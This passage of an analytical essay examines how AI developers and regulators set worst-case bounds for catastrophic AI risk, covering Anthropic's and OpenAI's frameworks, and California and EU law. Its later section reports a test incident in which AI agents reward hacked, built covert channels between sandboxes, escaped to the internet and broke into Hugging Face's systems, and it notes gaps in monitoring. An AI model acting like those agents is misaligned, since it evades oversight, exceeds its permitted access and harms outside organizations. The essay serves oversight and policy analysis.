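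Anthropic has not published a complete model with numbers to compare with this one. Its August 2026 assessment of misalignment risk used a similar formula, but with words in place of numbers. For biology, Anthropic bases its best estimates of real-world uplift on an unpublished probabilistic model, though it did publish two limits from its threat analysis, 2.8 times and 5 times. If those ratios applied to the chance of a successful attack in the invented example, AI would add 180 deaths a year at the lower limit and 400 at the upper.

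The limits for "acceptable" and "significant additional risk" differ by a factor of about 2.2, much less than the uncertainty about the number of attempts. Anthropic may have good reasons for its limits, but without the model behind them, outsiders can't tell whether they would hold if one assumption changed. Anthropic also applied limits designed for real-world uplift to a written planning exercise. It called this conservative because such exercises leave out practical obstacles.

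Amazon used history to narrow one of the inputs, the chance that each plan would succeed. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate that chance, then compared the average estimates with how often known attempts had succeeded. The comparison gives the experts' judgment a reference point outside the company. But the estimates are still opinions about plans that nobody carried out, and past attackers did not have AI.

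Risk models are more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting deaths. If a classifier stops nine out of ten attempts to get help from the model, it removes about 90% of the added harm whether there are two attempts a year or 20. A developer can therefore choose between safeguards without knowing how many lives either would save. The comparison is less reliable when attackers respond by switching to another model.

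### Safety cases

A safety case brings the other kinds of evidence together. The developer states a conclusion, such as that the risk from a model is low, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge a particular claim instead of accepting or rejecting a general assurance. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, published with reviews by an internal team and METR. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, so a mistake would have had few consequences.

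Outside review can find mistakes in the evidence. In Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, METR (2026) found a missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no." Anthropic's August report also contains a review by Claude. That review may catch errors too, but Claude can't independently judge an argument about whether Claude models are dangerous.

A well-structured argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If a conclusion requires five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. When claims share an assumption, as some in Anthropic's August report do, several can fail if that assumption is wrong.

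### What happened to the margin

Engineers add margin when evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, did this with a sixfold buffer in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Tests were supposed to give a warning early enough that a model trained with six times as much effective compute would still be below the danger level.

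How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. A developer would use it up in a little over nine months if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and in just over six months if it grew thirtyfold. Anthropic originally tested every three months, so the buffer left time for a late or mistaken result.

To set the buffer, however, Anthropic had to predict what a model six times larger in these terms could do. In October 2024, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions." It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The revised policy replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because staff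 had found that three months led to rushed work.

Anthropic also came to rely on applying safeguards early, as with the precautionary ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "wider safety margin" for cyber classifiers, which means they will block some harmless requests. In both cases the margin now comes from the safeguards instead of the distance between the model's capabilities and the threshold. This is a sensible response to uncertain tests, but classifiers offer no protection if someone steals the model and runs it without them.

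Once every new model passes a test, the score can't show how far the latest model is from a threshold, or whether it is slightly or far more dangerous than the last. Anthropic saw this problem in 2025 with a set of questions about creative biology. It gave the test little weight and warned of a "frog-boiling effect," in which gradual improvements hide the moment when a model crosses a threshold.

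Anthropic's later judgments about novel weapons suggest that its models are getting closer to the threshold. In May 2025, it considered Opus 4 still far from the next level of concern. In February 2026, it rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty." By June, it called the decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models," and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold's wording changed during this time, so the judgments are not perfectly comparable.

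The November system card for Mythos 5.2 shows how difficult it is to measure the margin between a model and a capability threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise in which participants used the model on two scientific problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have counted as crossing it, and the margin cannot be calculated without that number.

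### Whether the engineering comparison holds

Design-basis reasoning assumes that engineers can list the threats and measure how far a structure is from its limit, and that society can survive an event that exceeds the limit. Each assumption is less certain for AI than for a sea wall or a reactor.

The case for a usable list of threats is strongest for misuse, because governments have studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for decades and an AI model doesn't change the basic kinds. One objection is that a general-purpose model can help with far more than a reactor can do, so its developer is likely to miss a threat. Amazon's trial supports this concern, because it found material uplift only in the radiological domain, which Anthropic's policy leaves out and OpenAI's framework puts on a secondary list. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it left tests for radiological weapons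 to the US Department of Energy and did not publish the results.

Defenders of the current lists can reply that developers left out radiological weapons on purpose. Amazon's scenarios involved at least 100 casualties, a threshold far below what Anthropic counts as a catastrophe, and one trial of one model does not show what other models can do. This is a good reply for known weapons, but it also means that somebody must revisit each exclusion when new evidence arrives, as the NRC's analysts do for attackers. The premise that omissions are deliberate is much weaker for misaligned models, which have no comparable history from which to draw up a list.

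Measuring how close a model is to the limit is even harder. Engineers can compare the heights of a wave and a sea wall in meters, but no common unit connects a score on a virology test with the chance of a successful attack. Uplift trials come closer to measuring that risk because they test how much a model helps people carry out relevant tasks. Models may also improve suddenly instead of steadily. Engineers arguably face similar problems, since nobody has measured a 10,000-year flood and TEPCO's tsunami estimates for Fukushima were badly wrong. They handle this uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, and AI developers can do the same.

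That answer justifies using uncertain measurements, but AI measurements also go out of date much faster. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later, a delay as long as Anthropic's interval between rounds of tests. The reanalysis came nine months after that and found that newer models had stopped making some of the old mistakes. A sea wall stays the same height while engineers study the waves, but for AI the premise holds only if developers repeat the measurements faster than models improve, and the most informative trials are also the slowest.

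Whether society could recover from an event worse than the bound matters most, because every design basis accepts some chance of such an event. Nuclear regulators can tolerate that chance because society could respond even to a terrible accident and build better plants. Society might not be able to recover from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

A failure of an AI safeguard would not necessarily be a catastrophe. A model can cross a capability threshold without anyone using it for an attack, and an attacker still needs materials, skill and time, during which the police may intervene. A developer can fix a jailbreak, and companies can recover from most cyberattacks. The August report likewise argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, although Anthropic considers both likely to be mitigated when they come from the kinds of misalignment it thinks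 most probable.

Developers can use design-basis reasoning for reversible harm much as engineers do, by choosing a bound, accepting a small chance of exceeding it and learning from failures. If the harm is irreversible, they would need evidence before the first failure that this chance is extremely small. A trial with 153 people can't provide that evidence, and neither can a risk model whose main input could be wrong by a factor of ten.

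## How competition and regulators shape the bound

Because the evidence is so uncertain, much depends on the judgment of whoever sets the bound. American nuclear plant operators prepare for a design basis threat that their regulator writes, but AI developers mostly write their own. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

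This arrangement also exposes the bound to competition. The threat the NRC defines applies to every reactor, so no owner can undercut another by preparing for weaker attackers. An AI developer that chooses a stricter worst case than its rivals bears the added expense alone and can lose customers to them.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the danger a model poses with its safeguards in place, whatever other developers are doing. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

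One company's marginal risk can be far smaller than the total risk from all companies. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together they raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. Because an attacker banned by one company can sign up with another, withdrawing any one model would leave the chance at about 3%. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the five together tripled the chance of an attack.

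A fixed marginal limit can also let total risk climb indefinitely. Suppose four developers each promise that no model they release will add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already on the market. Each releases three models a year, all exactly at the limit. The total rises by 1.2 points in the first year and 3.6 points over three years, though every developer has kept its promise. A limit of one point on the total increase would have blocked the eleventh release, in the first year.

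Marginal reasoning is legitimate in some cases, since withdrawing a model that adds no danger protects nobody and deprives its users of a useful tool. But it works better for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker needs only one model, so a second one of the same quality adds little danger, whereas a model that sabotages the company running it causes additional damage even if every rival's model might do the same.

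Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." One company can't avoid those risks, but a regulator with authority over all the developers could reduce them.

### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic's policy used to set an absolute standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, quote its earlier promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise. The argument for doing so has five steps:

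1. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and the total is what matters to society.
2. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, so the world could end up less safe.
4. One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and governments are not close to imposing them on everyone.
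5. A company should therefore promise only what it can do regardless of its rivals, and press for the rest to become an industry-wide standard.

A developer's pause makes the world safer if it removes more risk than it adds by leaving more of the field to less careful companies. Anthropic's argument requires the added risk to be greater than the removed risk in at least some realistic cases, but the company has published no estimate of either. It also acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen," though it considers that situation likely enough to prepare for.

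The claim about safety research depends on the most useful work needing the most capable models, and on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would take its place. Both are plausible. Some problems, such as models that recognize when someone is testing them, may appear only in very capable systems. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will pause, including those that are less careful than they think.

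The fourth step is better supported. Anthropic reported that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place on its own and at reasonable cost, so its difficulty was with higher levels, such as security against the most capable states. It considered defining those levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. In 2023 it had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was usually too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and federal policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

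Williams and Freund mention another justification, based on incentives inside the company. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers an expensive upgrade or a pause, the people responsible for declaring it have a reason not to. This is a weakness of any framework where the developer judges its own models. Weakening the consequences reduces the temptation, but so would having someone else make the judgment.

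As a result, Anthropic's own plans differ from its recommendations for the industry, most of all for models that could automate AI research. It expects its industry-wide recommendation for these models to require roughly SL4 security. For itself, it promises ambitious security research projects, central records of all its critical development work that AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and published risk reports. These measures are useful, but none commits Anthropic to a particular level of security before it uses such a model.

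### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic made some stronger promises in an appendix, but they depend on what its competitors do. The two promises that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | Promise | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
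| All close competitors are careful | Strong evidence that each of them can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | None specified | None specified | Only by choice |

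The last row is not in the appendix. It covers the cases where the other rows' conditions fail, which are the cases the collective-action argument is about. Because the second row requires *all* close competitors to be careful, one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

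Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Competitors keep much of their security secret, and a company under commercial pressure might be too quick to conclude that a rival is careless. Anthropic therefore says developers should invest in showing others that they are safe, which would at least make the second situation easier to recognize.

Anthropic also added a procedural check on marginal-risk arguments. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board and the trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. When Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits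 of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, so the executives who write the report will probably judge that first.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

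The public announcement is a good feature because critics and regulators would know exactly when the bound had moved. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own to 60% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but it tests only for added risk, and the rival's release has already made such tests easier to pass.

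Anthropic had a similar escape clause before version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version applied if any developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. These clauses let Anthropic lower its high starting standard if others fell short, as OpenAI still can. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it if others are careful or far behind.

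### Whether dropping the pause was a mistake

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favorably. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option because a commitment that a company won't follow in practice misleads everyone who relies on it.

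The main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A public promise is harder to break than a private one. If a company gave up revenue by halting sales of its best model because it thought the model was too dangerous, governments would probably pay attention. A risk report that described the danger as unacceptable but justified going ahead would have much less effect. If the real problem is that developers can't coordinate, giving up the strongest available signal of danger makes coordination harder.

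Williams and Freund soften this objection by noting that they had never thought a pause likely, and that the escape clause already made the promise conditional. This is fair as a prediction of what Anthropic would have done, but it doesn't help people who had trusted the promise, since Anthropic let many of them believe it was binding.

Honesty about constraints also doesn't explain why the replacement promises are so modest. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Neither would have put it at much of a disadvantage in a race. They also object that Anthropic chooses its goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow conditions. In April, two months after version 3.0, Anthropic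 partly addressed this objection by giving the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

Another criticism follows from Anthropic's own argument that only collective action can contain the risk. If so, the company should push hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought it had not pushed hard enough. Anthropic's chief executive later went further, acknowledging in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough," though they had seemed to be all that was possible. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

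In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubted that developers should set the limits. He agreed with Amodei about the commercial race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from rules that hold everyone in their current positions. That incentive is a reason for someone without a stake in the race to set the limits. It doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine.

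### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Karpf also noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favorably to Amodei's essay. OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

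On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes their two principles. The first is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and may loosen the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

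Unlike most existing frameworks, the proposal would set the bound for the whole field. It would also limit the general ability of a model instead of tracking particular dangers such as help with weapons. For this, OpenAI favors a measure called perplexity. When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

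loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in six, the loss falls to about 1.79. A shared limit would be a number that a developer's models may not go below until the safety milestone is met.

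The measure is simple, and it captures improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for tracking progress and thanked OpenAI for publishing its own figures, which help competitors see how advanced its models are. Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees several drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and notes that it reflects only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Developers would also have to agree on the test text and keep it out of training, because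 a model that has memorized the text will predict it almost perfectly.

The larger gaps are in the rules around the measure. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not propose a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a reasonable description of the proposal so far, because developers can't comply with a limit that has no value, and if each company decides for itself when the safeguards are sufficient, each will in effect follow its own rule. But it is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that developers can raise only with proof of better safeguards could bind them for years.

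### What California and the EU leave to the developer

Legislators have so far regulated the framework more than the bound it sets. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and manages risks from internal use of its models. The statute defines catastrophic risk, but the developer decides where to set the thresholds and which safeguards are adequate. It may also weaken either, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

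A law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks makes voluntary promises enforceable, which matters most for a developer tempted to ignore its own rules quietly. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can break the law by missing a specific level of security it committed to, and a violation is much harder to show if it promised only "appropriate" security.

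The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Developers that sign it must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This probably explains why OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation and loss of control while its voluntary one has no thresholds for them. For each risk, developers must define measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also explain why they consider the risk at a given tier acceptable. If it isn't acceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it. Developers still propose the tiers themselves, along with the security goal that specifies which attackers they will defend against.

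Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the AI Act's duties apply to every provider of the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

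| Decision | US nuclear security | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms to cover | Regulator | Statute | Act and code |
| The worst case to design against | Regulator | Developer | Developer, with reasons |
| Whether safeguards are sufficient | Regulator | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can challenge it |
| Whether operation may begin | Regulator, by license | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can restrict sales |

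The Commission's power to reject a developer's reasoning could matter more than the fines. If the Commission told one company that a tier was too lenient, others would have to consider whether theirs was too, and individual cases could gradually establish a common minimum. This power would also weaken the collective-action argument in Europe, because a careless rival would face the same regulator.

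### Federal review before release

The US federal government does not license AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Review before release has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government testing body that has tried to break Anthropic's classifiers. Such tests can find serious weaknesses, but a developer can stop cooperating, and a rival that never takes part saves time.

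Developers have asked for more regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "evaluation gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. OpenAI argued that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress. Later in September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and a link between national and international standards. In November, Amodei (2026) was still proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and listed steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken toward them.

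An evaluation gate would shift the choice of bound from companies to the government only if the government also set the pass mark. A law that required independent testing but let each company define what level is dangerous would improve the evidence without changing the bound. Federal officials would also need enough expertise and computing power to test models that even their developers find hard to assess.

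### Whether EU law covers internal testing

The first major test of the EU's powers concerns models that had not had an ordinary public release. During tests in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organization. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

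The legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents. The plain wording of the exemption supports the view that it did not, since the agents were undergoing tests. The exemption is also sensible, because a developer needs to be able to examine a dangerous model before anyone else can use it.

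The text of the Act gives the Commission two possible replies. The first is that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use, and this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition weakens this reply, because it covers only deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and the agents ended up in the real world without anyone meaning to test them there.

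The duty to cover development seems the stronger ground, although it is easier to apply to earlier versions of a model already on sale than to a model the company never releases. If the lawyers are right, a developer's legal worst case in Europe would begin at release and exclude harm that a model does during training or testing. California's law is clearer, because it requires a developer's framework to cover the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

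## Incidents that fell outside the assumed worst case

The breaches that the European Commission is looking into happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models, a stage that the companies' frameworks covered only thinly. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. None of these incidents is known to have caused harm close to the frameworks' severity thresholds. They still help test the bounds, as near misses do in aviation, because a worse event could have happened in the same way.

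### Three kinds of surprise

An incident can have a cause nobody expected, as when hijackers used airliners as weapons on September 11. It can happen in a place the framework doesn't cover, such as a test environment when the rules apply only to released products. Or it can happen because a required safeguard was not running.

An incident reveals a fault in the bounding case only if it had a cause the case didn't anticipate or happened somewhere the case didn't cover. If workers leave a flood gate open and an ordinary high tide comes in, engineers need better checks on the gate, not a higher design flood. Similarly, a developer that responds to a switched-off safeguard by revising the bounding case will rewrite a document that was correct. If the bounding case was wrong but the developer blames a switched-off safeguard, it will repair one fault and leave the same gap open elsewhere.

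Developers also have a legal reason to describe a lapse as something they didn't foresee. A large developer breaks California law if it fails to follow its published framework, but probably not if it failed to foresee something when it wrote the framework.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. No human had told the agents to do this. OpenAI published its account on August 26 in a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

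OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran it as many separate agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Instead, the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. They looked for the answers to their exercises and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Over several days, they combined login credentials already exposed online with previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers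 could already use, copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

The agents were trying to cheat, or "reward hack", which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

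Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. Some had read in public documents that the grader would also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a more convincing solution. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores.

The agents behaved differently from one another. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. Others recognized that the group was attacking real infrastructure and declined to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that tested only one of these agents could have reached the wrong conclusion about the rest.

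Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the research organization Redwood Research. Their report covers June 26 to July 13, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out the first warning signs, which came in May. Because the report is about the agents' behavior, the public explanation of why OpenAI's staff didn't act sooner comes mainly from OpenAI.

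### Why the agents were stronger as a group

The message board made the agents much more capable than any one of them would have been alone. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of working out any given step. One agent has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three. If 300 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 0.03%.

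If the agents share every discovery, the chance that at least one of them works out a given step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance that the group works out all three steps is about 86%. These figures are invented and real discoveries are not independent, but the example shows how a test of isolated agents can badly underestimate what the same model can do when its copies cooperate.

OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool because teams of agents are useful. It believes the agents generalized from this training when they improvised their own communication channels. During one training run that contributed to the research model, serious forms of unauthorized communication became more common. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also points out that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their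 environment. The company had therefore unintentionally strengthened some of the tendencies behind the attack.

### What OpenAI monitored

Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored many of its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. It focused on the activities it considered most dangerous, which did not include the tests in this incident.

| Activity | Reasoning monitored before the incident | Requirement by late August |
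|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on frontier models | Many runs | All runs with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internal use of coding agents | A significant majority | Wider coverage, with the goal of including all work with tools |
| ExploitGym tests | None of those in this incident | All tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra | No separate rule | All use with tools, since August 7 |

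OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards for these tests. A classifier that blocks dangerous hacking would also have blocked the exercises, so OpenAI would not have learned what the model could do without it. But OpenAI could have monitored the tests without interfering with them, so that reason doesn't explain why monitoring was absent. Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

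The product's other safeguards might have helped too. In later experiments, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software that customers' models use could reduce its tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These were preliminary tests on a known problem, so the improvement might be smaller for an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had expanded its monitoring after the incident and improved at least some of it with hindsight. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had already received several alerts.

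| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Evidence that agents had taken control of the shared service | Took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
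| July 19 | Unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had the June alert two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20.

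The June monitoring tool worked, and the responders found the message board. But OpenAI had no clear rule for when such a discovery should stop a test, and no way to make sure that the people in charge understood it. These missed warnings are therefore not a fault in the bounding case.

### Which parts of OpenAI's bounding case failed

The most obvious fault was a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Neither requirement applied to the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it and had not placed any model at Critical before Astra, which played no part in the incident.

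This division makes sense when the main danger is misuse, because criminals can't use a model that only OpenAI's staff can reach. It works less well when the model itself is the assumed threat. An agent in a test can already run code, use tools and look for a way out, and it may have fewer safeguards than the public version. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about the field in general, warning that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself."

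OpenAI had also misjudged the cause. It designed its network controls to prevent unauthorized connections and set their strictness according to what it calls its "understanding of the threat at the time." It did not expect a group of agents to pool their discoveries, find unknown flaws and attack another company to cheat on a test. The idea of a misaligned model was familiar, and the framework's secondary list included undermining safeguards. The attack was surprising because a hard exercise and a great deal of time were enough to produce it, without any lasting hostile goal.

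The capability threshold is harder to judge. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments." This finding is close to one of the framework's two conditions for Critical, but OpenAI describes Astra as the first model at this level.

The cases could be distinguished because a group of agents carried out the attack, not one agent, and because exposed credentials made it easier. But the framework's definition doesn't exclude a model that works through many copies of itself, and OpenAI's later tests of Astra allowed for such copies. Either the research model may have reached Critical without OpenAI noticing, or a model below Critical could break into another company during development. Either possibility is a reason to require safeguards earlier.

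The damage from the incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot," was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. The definition therefore didn't fail, and someone could argue that the framework was never meant to prevent an event this small. That argument holds for the damage that occurred, but the way it occurred is much less reassuring. OpenAI did not choose where the agents went, and the same protections would have been missing if the agents had found a hospital's systems more useful than a dataset.

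### OpenAI's response

OpenAI stopped work with the research model's family by July 23 and locked away the weights. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, it then delayed its largest planned run until August 28, more than five weeks after disclosing its part in the incident. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

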